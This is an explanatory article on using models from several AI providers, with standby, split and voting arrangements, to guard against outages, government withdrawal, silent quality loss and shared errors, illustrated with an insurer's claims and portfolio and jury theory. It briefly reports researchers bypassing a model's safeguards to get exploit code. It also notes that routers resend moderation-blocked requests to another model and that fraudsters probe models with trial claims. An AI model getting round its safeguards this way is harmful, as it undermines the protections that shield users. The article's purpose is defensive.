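# Using several AI providers to guard against the failure or manipulation of one model

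## What it means to spread work across AI providers

An organisation that uses AI models to answer questions, write code or make decisions can buy all of that work from one company or divide it among several. If it divides the work and one company's model stops working, starts making mistakes or is manipulated, it can still use the others. Investors spread money over many assets for much the same reason, and engineers have long built aircraft controls on a related principle. The value of this precaution depends mostly on whether the models tend to fail at the same time.

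An imaginary motor insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and images, reads the claim form, the photographs and the garage's estimate, and decides whether to pay. The provider is the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The host is the company whose computers run the model for the insurer. The provider and the host are often the same company, but they can be different. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that Google Cloud would offer its models, which put them on all three major US cloud platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). One host can also carry models from many providers. Amazon's Bedrock service has more than a hundred models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Haranas reported in *AWS Rejects AI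 Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (2026).

An insurer that uses models from two providers may run both on one host, so an outage in that host's data centres would stop both. An insurer that rents a single OpenAI model from two hosts can keep working if one host goes down, but the model will make the same mistakes on both.

Between the insurer's claims system and the models there is usually a router, software that chooses which model receives each request. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, part of the documentation of one commercial router, describes the simplest use. The customer lists models in order of preference, and when the first returns an error, the router tries the next. The same router spreads requests for any one model over several hosts, favouring cheap ones that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. (OpenRouter uses the word "provider" for the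 host, so its documentation takes some translating.)

### Standby, split and joint decision

An organisation with more than one model can arrange them in three basic ways. In a standby, one model does the work and another takes over if the first fails. In a split, each model handles a different share of the decisions. In a joint decision, several models answer the same question and a rule, often a majority vote, combines their answers.

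Suppose one of the insurer's models goes down one morning. If it is the main model in a standby arrangement, the router gets an error and sends the claims to the second model, and claimants notice little. If three models split the claims evenly, about 333 of the day's claims stall until the router or an employee reassigns them, while the rest go through as usual. If three models decide each claim jointly, the other two still answer every claim, but there is no third model to break a tie.

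Now suppose the provider updates the model, and the new version wrongly refuses claims for hail damage, which make up 40 of the 1,000. The standby doesn't start, because a wrong refusal letter is not among the triggers that OpenRouter lists, which are downtime, rate limits, over-long inputs and moderation flags. Software can detect all of those without knowing whether an answer is true. The insurer keeps wrongly refusing 40 claims a day until a person notices.

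Ordinary software has a partial fix for this. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described systems in which a task-specific acceptance test checks each result and calls in an alternate program when a result fails. The insurer could require every refusal to cite a clause that appears in the policy. But Avizienis pointed out that errors the test misses still go through, and a model that misreads the hail clause may well cite it correctly and pass.

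The split does better on hail. If claims go to the three models at random, about 13 customers a day get wrong refusals instead of 40. The problem is also easier to notice, because one model's refusal rate for hail is far above the other two, and a routine report ought to show that. Sending all the hail claims to one model would lose both advantages. A split doesn't reduce mistakes on average, though. With three models, there are three chances of a bad update, each doing a third of the damage, so the insurer has swapped rare large failures for more frequent small ones.

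Using several providers also makes answers less consistent. An engineer writing on tianpan.co (2026) notes that two companies' models, unlike two copies of one program, disagree systematically, so the same person can get a materially different answer to the same question depending on which model receives it. The engineer says the buyer has traded "a rare, loud problem for a constant, quiet one". That seems right when work is split between models, since two drivers with identical dents may get different letters on any day, but it is too harsh for a standby model, which answers only while the first is out.

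A joint decision can correct the hail fault on each claim, even if no one anticipated it. Two of the three models vote to pay, and the insurer pays. With only two models, the insurer sees that they disagree but has no majority to follow, so a human assessor has to look at 40 more claims a day. Similarly, Avizienis noted that two versions of a piece of software can detect a disagreement, but more than two are needed to find a consensus when one is wrong. The consensus can also be wrong if most of the versions contain the same error.

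Voting is expensive, since it means paying for three models' answers on every claim, and it may not improve the results. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) put yes-or-no questions to three GPT models and three Llama models, all now old, and took a majority vote within each trio. The votes mostly scored between the best and worst members. On average, they fell 3.7 percentage points below the best member for the GPT trio and 10.5 points for the Llama trio. Each trio came from a single provider, so this is weak evidence about mixing providers, but it does show that a vote can score lower than a good model alone when the other models are worse.

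The joint decision also has the longest history of these arrangements. In 1834, when a computer was a person who did calculations, Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate and independent computers make the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Avizienis and others applied this idea to software as N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, because copying a program also copies its faults. Engineers have used such fault-tolerant software for railway switching, flight control and monitoring nuclear reactors.

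### The comparison with investing

An investor who owns one mining company loses a great deal if the mine floods, but one who owns fifty companies in different businesses hardly notices. Spreading the money removes the risk specific to one company, but risks that all fifty share, such as a recession, remain however many companies the investor adds.

The economist Harry Markowitz built portfolio theory on this point. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) argued that holding many securities cannot average the risk away, because their returns are "too intercorrelated". He gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways with utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in one industry tend to do badly together. The number of holdings is therefore a poor guide to diversification. In *Markowitz Revisited*,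 Markowitz (1976) restated for practitioners that when holdings tend strongly to move together, the portfolio's returns vary widely "no matter how many holdings it has".

An insurer that uses models from three providers can fall back on the others if one has an outage or ships a botched update. Shared risks are harder to see. If all three models had learned the same wrong rule about hail from the same web pages, using three providers wouldn't protect the insurer from that error. An event or flaw that makes several models or services fail at once is called a common cause.

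*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on AI systems that manage institutional money, describes 21 AI agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. If one language model underlies all of them, their shared errors can turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The paper proposes drawing the agents from several models and including ordinary optimisation programs that use no language model. An insurer could likewise use several models and add checks that don't rely on a language model. A plain program that checks dates against the policy, or a human assessor who looks at every fiftieth claim, may differ more from the insurer's first model than any rival company's model does.

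The comparison with an investment portfolio fits best when claims are split among providers, but it can mislead even there. A portfolio's return is an average, so a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. Claims may average out in the insurer's accounts, but a driver wrongly refused gets nothing from a stranger's correct payment. If the models instead vote on each claim, the majority can be right more often than the best single model, whereas a portfolio can never return more than its best share. For example, if three models are each wrong on a different tenth of the claims, at most one is wrong on any given claim, so the majority is always right. If all three are wrong on the same tenth, voting gains nothing.

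An adversary can time an attack to hurt a particular victim, as a fraudster can with an insurer, whereas a recession isn't aimed at any one investor. Security specialists raised a version of this worry when nearly every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows, which they called a monoculture, after the farmer's single crop. In AI, a monoculture means that many organisations depend on the same model, or on models that fail alike. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that spare machines protect well against random faults but hardly at all against an attack that can reach every machine with the same flaw.

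A gang that wants false insurance claims paid can submit small trial claims until some phrasing or doctored photograph works, then save it for the week after a storm, when nobody has time to check. Last year's record of which models failed together is a poor guide to failures that an attacker deliberately seeks out. If claims are split among models, the gang can resubmit a claim until it reaches the weakest one. With a majority vote among three models, it has to fool at least two of them on the same claim. A standby model can also give a blocked request a second chance. By default, OpenRouter treats a moderation flag like any other error, so when the first model's filter blocks a request, OpenRouter sends it to the next model in the list.

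The insurer can test directly whether models fail together, while the investor has to estimate how securities move together. Markowitz advised making that estimate from statistics, corrected by the judgment of practical men, and an investor can do little more, since nobody can rerun a crash with different shares. The insurer can give every candidate model the same 5,000 old claims whose right outcome it knows, and count the claims that two models both get wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on standard test questions in roughly this way and found that some pairs share their mistakes much more than others. Inspection reveals less than testing, because an insurer can ask who hosts a model and read what the provider publishes about it, but generally can't examine the inner workings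 of commercial models. Any test result is valid only until a provider changes its model.

### Whether the models differ enough

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it is often right where the first is wrong. People disagree about whether models from different companies meet that condition.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, are optimistic about using different models. They argue that hard problems are full of approaches that look promising and lead nowhere, and that "what traps one model might not trap another built or trained differently". Asking a model to criticise its own work is a poor substitute, because the criticism comes from the same training data as the error. If those data lack information about some chemical interaction, the critique will generally lack it too. This is a good argument for using a different model as the checker.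 It is weaker support for the claim that any two companies' products are different enough, since the evidence comes mostly from the history of science and from mathematical models of groups. Singer and Garzino Demo think the deepest differences are in training data and architecture, the basic design of the model, and two rival products may share much of both.

In *The Correlated Risk of Frontier AI Model Subscriptions*, the newsletter writer softcurrency argues that models from different providers tend to make the same mistakes. The article criticizes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who subscribes to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude and consults them as a council. Because all four learned from much the same internet text, softcurrency argues, consulting them together cancels their random errors but leaves their shared false beliefs in place, and their agreement makes those beliefs seem more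 credible. Engineers replied that the companies use different settings, human raters and ways of splitting text into pieces, and that averaging many imperfect predictors is a proven technique. Softcurrency answered that these differences mainly change style and emphasis, and that averaging works when the predictors err separately. Designers of older systems could arrange this by hiding some of the data from each predictor, but that isn't possible with models already trained on the internet.

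The measurements so far don't fully support either side. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models made more similar errors, even across providers. softcurrency overstates this result by concluding that the leading models make exactly the same mistakes, since in the other 40% of cases the two wrong answers differ and a joint decision would reveal the difference. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, found that the failures of five models were only partly shared. For programs written by AI, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found strongly correlated failures overall, but much less overlap between some pairs of models. Tieman and Markou's position is probably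 the most defensible. They hold that the number of models or providers proves nothing about independence and that an extra vote may add no real redundancy, but that buyers can find better pairs by testing.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Singer and Garzino Demo are writing about scientific discovery, where one model's success is enough if somebody can recognise it. softcurrency accepts that several models help with brainstorming but objects to using them to establish facts, where the user may have only their agreement to go on. Assessing claims is closer to establishing facts. Software engineers had a similar argument about independently written programs, which was never fully settled. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability over a single version,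 but no agreement about how much.

Guarding against a plain outage only requires a second service that is up when the first is down, so two models that make identical decisions about hail would work well.

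## Decide which failures need covering

Outages are the easiest failure to notice, and many organisations can wait for them to end. On 14 December 2025, a network routing mistake disrupted Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). If the motor insurer's 1,000 daily claims came in evenly around the clock, about 54 would have been delayed, none for much more than an hour. But a breakdown service whose model talks to drivers stranded on a motorway could not have waited.

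The substitute doesn't always have to come from another provider. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that a configuration mismatch in January 2026 caused about two hours of errors for users of that model. A customer could probably have switched to a different Claude model. Doing so would have been unlikely to help in December, when several Claude models failed together. Nobody can tell beforehand how many of a provider's models an outage will affect, so another provider's model is the safer backup for work that can't wait.

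Other failures last for weeks, or go on without anyone noticing, and a substitute that works for one may be useless for another.

### Withdrawal by order of a government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

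US citizens could still use both models under the directive. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, the directive was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

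The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases from every leading provider. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, but a buyer should still consider the possibility, because a second American provider's newest model might then become unavailable along with the first.

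Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers who rented it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms, so using a second host did not protect them. Some customers got Mythos back sooner. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had already let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

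Fable had also changed slightly when it came back. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic's system sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested Fable on 11 June would have needed to test it again.

The suspension probably did less harm than its length suggests. Fable had been on sale for three days, so most organisations could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Opus 4.8 was a possible substitute that needed no new supplier. Losing a model after organising work around it for a year would be much worse.

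*The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Michael Pelosi, an executive at Anthropic's Canadian competitor Cohere, took the suspension as a reason for organisations to control the "off switch" themselves. An organisation that runs an openly published model on its own computers gets most of that control. Cohere sells alternatives to Anthropic's models, so the advice isn't disinterested, but it does address a risk that a second rented model may share with the first. Anthropic extended the suspension to every customer in order to comply, although Dunham's article describes the order itself as covering every customer in the world. Customers outside the target of an order can therefore lose a model too.

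### Exclusion of a provider from a market

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic removed a whole provider, including its older models, from some customers' lists. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

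On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

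The courts then divided. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Almost nine months after the ban began, contractors still couldn't know how the dispute would end.

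Agencies coped very unevenly. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding, and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* cites a spokesman who said they had moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools. NASA had one chatbot based on Claude and was planning another, with no clear alternative for either. The Department of Health and Human Services shut Claude off before telling its divisions to work out what depended on it, when it should have done the reverse.

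The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, and a person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the ban had proved that decision right. StateChat kept working, but it moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's information now stopped at May 2024 instead of June 2025. Losing thirteen months of events matters to diplomats, and an employee who hadn't heard about the change might not notice that an answer was out of date.

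Some organisations may not have known how far they depended on Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI disclosures of 20 agencies, found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and said this was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's disclosure didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude for cybersecurity through the company Andesite AI, which reached it through Amazon's Bedrock. An organisation that looks only at its own contracts with providers will miss indirect use like this.

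Contractors had more to rebuild. Palantir, whose data-analysis software the military uses, would have to replace Claude and rewrite parts of its product, a source told Air Force Times. Developers at the Pentagon stood to lose the AI agents they had made to sift large amounts of data, and some staff were putting off the change. Ten defence companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

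Switching models also brings new mistakes. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn, a researcher who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, says staff would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement made different ones.

If a provider is excluded, an organisation needs a substitute that its customers and regulators already accept, from another provider. Anthropic had been cleared to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal, so a replacement that began similar vetting in March would have been cleared about a year after the deadline.

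### Quiet loss of quality

A model can also get worse while the service appears to work normally. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. The first began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second was a wrong setting on one type of server. From 25 August, it put odd characters or broken code into some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days, and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for the chips it runs on. For almost two weeks, it caused the system running Claude Haiku 3.5 to select poorer output more often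 than it should have.

Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began. Detailed reports from users helped the company find the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A customer with a handful of test questions could easily miss a fault that the model's own developer missed for weeks.

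A standby model would not have taken over, because no error appeared. Splitting claims among the models might have revealed the fault, but late. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). If Sonnet 4 handled a third of the insurer's claims, that would be fewer than three claims a day, not all of them decided wrongly, which is too few to stand out in a routine report. If the rate of the worst hour had lasted all day, the fault would have affected about 53 claims, enough for somebody to notice. A joint decision by all three models could have corrected individual claims from the first day, if the other two models got them right.

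A second host running the same model would also have helped, because the routing fault was in the systems that served the model. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud service.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Users complained for six weeks before Anthropic traced it to three unrelated changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that several users cancelled their subscriptions. The underlying model had not changed, so customers who connected their own software directly to it were unaffected. Deliberate steering by a provider or an attack by an outsider could look much like these faults to a customer, except that someone would be trying to hide it.

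### Changes of price or terms, and retirement

Providers can change the terms of a service that still works well. Anthropic began keeping data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A firm that had promised its own clients faster deletion could not have used Fable without breaking that promise. Several subscription plans included Fable, up to a limit, until 7 July 2026, after which users needed usage credits. US agencies could get Anthropic's services for $1 a year under a government-wide deal, but an agency that plans around such a price should expect it to rise.

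Providers also retire old models. The District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. A retirement therefore leaves the customer with a different model. Customers can't realistically stay on the old version forever either. The appeals court in Washington remarked that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Providers usually give some notice of these changes, so an organisation may need only a tested alternative and a contract it can leave, rather than a second model running all the time.

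### Match the arrangement to the failure

The insurer can make a standby model more useful against unnoticed errors by having it re-examine a small sample of claims every day. If it checks 50 of the day's 1,000 claims, chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 wrongly refused hail claims is about 87% on the first day and 98% by the end of the second. This adds only about 5% to the number of claims that models have to read. A person still has to review the disagreements, though, and a single odd hail claim among several ordinary disagreements may go unnoticed for a few days.

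If the router fails, claims won't reach any of the models, however many there are. The insurer needs a second router, a direct connection to at least one model, or staff who can decide urgent claims by hand. Routers can also have faults that are hard to notice. In July 2026 LiteLLM, which makes router software, described a fault that stopped long sessions from reusing text the model had already processed. The only sign was a count that the company's monitoring didn't measure.

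The table assumes that the insurer has three models from different providers, and that the standby switches only when it receives an error.

| Failure | Standby | Split | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider has an outage | Helps: the error triggers the switch | Helps partly: a third of the work stalls until someone reassigns it | Helps: two models still answer, but they can tie |
| A government withdraws one model | Helps: an older model from the same provider may also do | Helps partly: other models can take over the stalled share | Helps: the others continue with one vote fewer |
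| A customer or government excludes a provider | Helps if the rules allow the substitute | Helps partly: the excluded provider's share has to move | Helps if the rules allow the remaining models |
| One model quietly gets worse | Does not help: no error appears, so nothing switches | Helps partly: fewer decisions suffer, and comparing models may expose the fault | Helps if the other two are right on the same question |
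| A provider raises prices or changes terms | Helps: the work can move to the substitute | Helps: the work can move gradually | Helps little: the insurer pays for every model on every claim until it replaces one |
| A provider retires a model | Helps if the insurer has tested the substitute | Helps: the other models can carry the work while the insurer tests a successor | Helps for a time: two models can continue, without a tie-breaker |
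| All the models make the same mistake | Does not help: the substitute is wrong too | Does not help: every share contains the mistake | Does not help: the models agree on the wrong answer |
| The insurer's router is down | Does not help: the router does the switching | Does not help: no model receives its share | Does not help: no model receives the question |

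## Work out how much another provider adds

Each new provider usually adds less protection than the one before. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on how often the providers' models fail together. A short formula from portfolio theory for this is the easiest place to start, though it doesn't fit every way of using several models.

### The floor under a portfolio's risk

An investor holds n assets in equal amounts. Each asset's return has the same variance σ², which is the average squared distance between the return and its mean, and every pair of assets has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that two returns have no tendency to rise and fall together, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do. The variance of the whole portfolio's return is then

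σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

This comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n² because the portfolio's return is an average. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many assets the investor adds.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the formula to groups of AI models to work out how much each new model contributes. Going from n to n + 1 models cuts the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/[n(n + 1)]. The second model removes half of all the variance that adding models can remove, the third removes a sixth, and the fourth a twelfth. The correlation ρ affects how much variance can be removed in total, but not these fractions.

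Real shares fit the formula well. In 1977 the economists Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber calculated the average risk of portfolios drawn at random from 3,290 securities. The standard deviation of the annual return (the square root of its variance) was 49% for one share, 30% for four, 21% for thirty and 19% for a thousand. The formula reproduces all of these figures with an average correlation of about 0.15.

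The motor insurer is in a similar position if it splits its claims among providers and worries about how much the cost of mistakes varies from month to month. If the monthly costs of different providers' mistakes had a correlation of 0.47, using three equally good providers would reduce the variance to 65% of its level with one. Using ten would reduce it to 52%, and it would stay above 47% however many the insurer used. The average cost wouldn't change.

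### From averages to votes

A vote can lower the average itself. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. It assumes that each voter chooses between two options and has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

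Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of claims, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of claims. Out of 1,000 claims a day, the insurer decides 28 wrongly, compared with 100 with one model.

Models that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, just as people who vote in secret and never talk to each other can, because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from the fact that votes don't influence each other.

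Suppose 5% of claims contain something that makes every model wrong. Each model errs independently on about 5.3% of the other 95%, so it is still wrong on 10% of claims overall. The chance that two given models are both wrong rises from 1% to about 5.3%, which makes the correlation between their errors (5.3% − 1%) ÷ (10% × 90%), or about 0.47. The majority is now wrong on all of the 5% and about 0.8% of the rest, for a total of 5.8% of claims, about twice the rate with independent errors.

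The table shows how many of the day's 1,000 claims a majority vote gets wrong.

| Models voting | Independent errors | All models fail on the same 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 58 |
| 5 | 9 | 51 |
| 7 | 3 | 50 |

Going from three models to five prevents about 19 wrong decisions a day if errors are independent, but only about six if the models share the flaw. With the shared flaw, going from five to seven prevents about one more, and adding models never brings the daily total below 50.

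The shared flaw also makes agreement between the models much less informative. If the errors are independent and the question is whether to pay, about one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong, compared with one two-to-one answer in ten. With the shared flaw, unanimous answers are wrong slightly more often than two-to-one answers (5.8% versus 5.3%). If the insurer's staff reviewed only the two-to-one decisions, they would read about 142 claims a day, correct seven or eight, and miss the 50 on which all three models agreed on the wrong answer.

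The insurer could replace one of the three models with an equally accurate one that doesn't have the flaw. That wouldn't improve the vote, because the other two would still outvote the new model on the 50 difficult claims. But the new model would get about 45 of them right, and those claims would now show up as disagreements that staff could check.

The common cause can also be in the evidence that all the models receive. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. A larger jury corrects for individual jurors who misread the evidence, but every juror still sees the same misleading hair. They prove that, if each juror is better than chance at reading the evidence, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading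 as the jury grows. That probability is typically below 1, so even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury may not be enough to convict, depending on how much doubt the court considers reasonable.

This description fits claims handling well. If a claimant sends a photograph of someone else's car, every model reads the same file, and an excellent model from a fourth provider may be misled as badly as the first three. Sending someone to look at the car would probably help more than adding the fourth model.

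The jury theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, which providers seldom are. If one model is wrong on 10% of claims and two others on 30%, their majority is wrong on 13.2% even with independent errors, so the insurer would do better to use the best model alone. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that if errors were independent and answers were combined optimally, the best group of a given size would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more than a better one that mostly repeats mistakes the group already makes.

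### Pairs of models don't reveal how the group fails

Chen shows that for three or more models, the insurer cannot calculate the all-wrong rate, β, from individual error rates and pairwise error correlations alone. β is the share of questions on which every model in the group is wrong, and two groups can match on every individual error rate and pairwise correlation but differ in β.

Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three quarters. In another case, each model is wrong alone on a quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter.

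In both versions, any two models are wrong together on exactly a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, but the group's results differ greatly between the two versions.

| | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent errors | 12.5% | 50% |
| Even number of wrong models | 0% | 75% |
| Odd number of wrong models | 25% | 25% |

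The group in which at least one provider is always right does worst in a vote, because its errors always come in pairs and two wrong votes are enough to win.

The same problem arises with models more accurate than those in the example, which nobody would buy because they are wrong on half of yes-or-no questions. If three models are each wrong on 10% of claims and every pairwise correlation is 0.47, the all-wrong rate can be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3%. The majority's error rate can be anywhere from 5.3% to 14.7%, and it is highest when the all-wrong rate is lowest. A buyer who knows only how accurate the models are and how strongly each pair's errors are correlated therefore can't tell whether a vote would beat a single model.

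The all-wrong rate, β, limits how accurate a group can be. When every model is wrong, a rule that picks one model's answer must pick a wrong answer, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This applies to a majority vote, a standby, and even a router that always chooses the best model for the question. Chen also points out that such a rule can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β. In the common-cause example, the maximum gain is 10% − 5%, or about five percentage points, and a vote among three models gains 4.2.

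However, a high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good result. In the version where the number of wrong models is always even, at least one model is right on every question, so a perfect selector would never make a mistake. But the majority is right only a quarter of the time. To get the other three quarters right, the insurer would need a way to tell which model to believe.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a rule that can produce an answer none of the models gave. If one model estimates a repair at £900, another at £1,100, and the true cost is £1,000, both are wrong but their average is right. A human assessor who ignores all the models can also be right when they are all wrong.

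### What went wrong with joint defaults before 2008

Banks and rating agencies had a similar problem with loans. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools many loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the payments. The safest slice loses money only if a large share of the borrowers default, so its value depends heavily on whether they default together. Banks estimated the losses on these pools with a family of models called Gaussian copulas. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the history of these models through documents and 114 interviews with people in the market.

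A simple Gaussian copula gives each borrower a hidden score that follows a bell curve. Part of the score reflects conditions that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and the rest is specific to the borrower. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. Turkmen and colleagues use the same construction for language models, with a wrong answer in place of a default. They prove that, if all pairs of models are equally correlated, even the best way of combining the answers leaves an error rate above zero, no matter how many models there are.

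That much agrees with the common-cause example, but the copula is inaccurate for very large pools. It predicts that the chance of complete failure falls towards zero as the pool grows, because a very large pool fails completely only if the common part of the score is extraordinarily bad. A real common cause, such as a rule that every model has learned wrongly, can make a pool of any size fail completely.

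The insurer could fit a Gaussian copula to the earlier example, matching each model's 10% error rate and the correlation of 0.47 between errors. For three models, the fitted copula would predict that all are wrong 3.7% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. For ten models, it would predict 1.3%, but the true rate would still be 5%, so an investor whose slice lost money only if all ten failed would underestimate the risk almost fourfold. The copula would also overestimate the error rate of a majority vote of three, predicting 8.5% instead of 5.8%. Chen found that the copula underestimated how often real models were all wrong too, by a factor of about 2.5 on one set of mathematics problems.

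One formula doesn't deserve all the blame for the financial crisis, because the correlations that people put into their models were also highly uncertain. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that modest errors in the inputs could be enough to make a security with the top AAA rating default. They argued that most of these securities could have earned their high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident about how likely borrowers were to default and how strongly the defaults were correlated.

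Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) offer what they call anecdotal evidence that a main cause of the ratings disaster was relying too much on models that left out economy-wide correlation. Because CDOs had such similar structures, a mistake in one rating model affected many of them. Salmon (2009) reported in *Recipe for Disaster* that people largely ignored warnings while the formula was making so much money.

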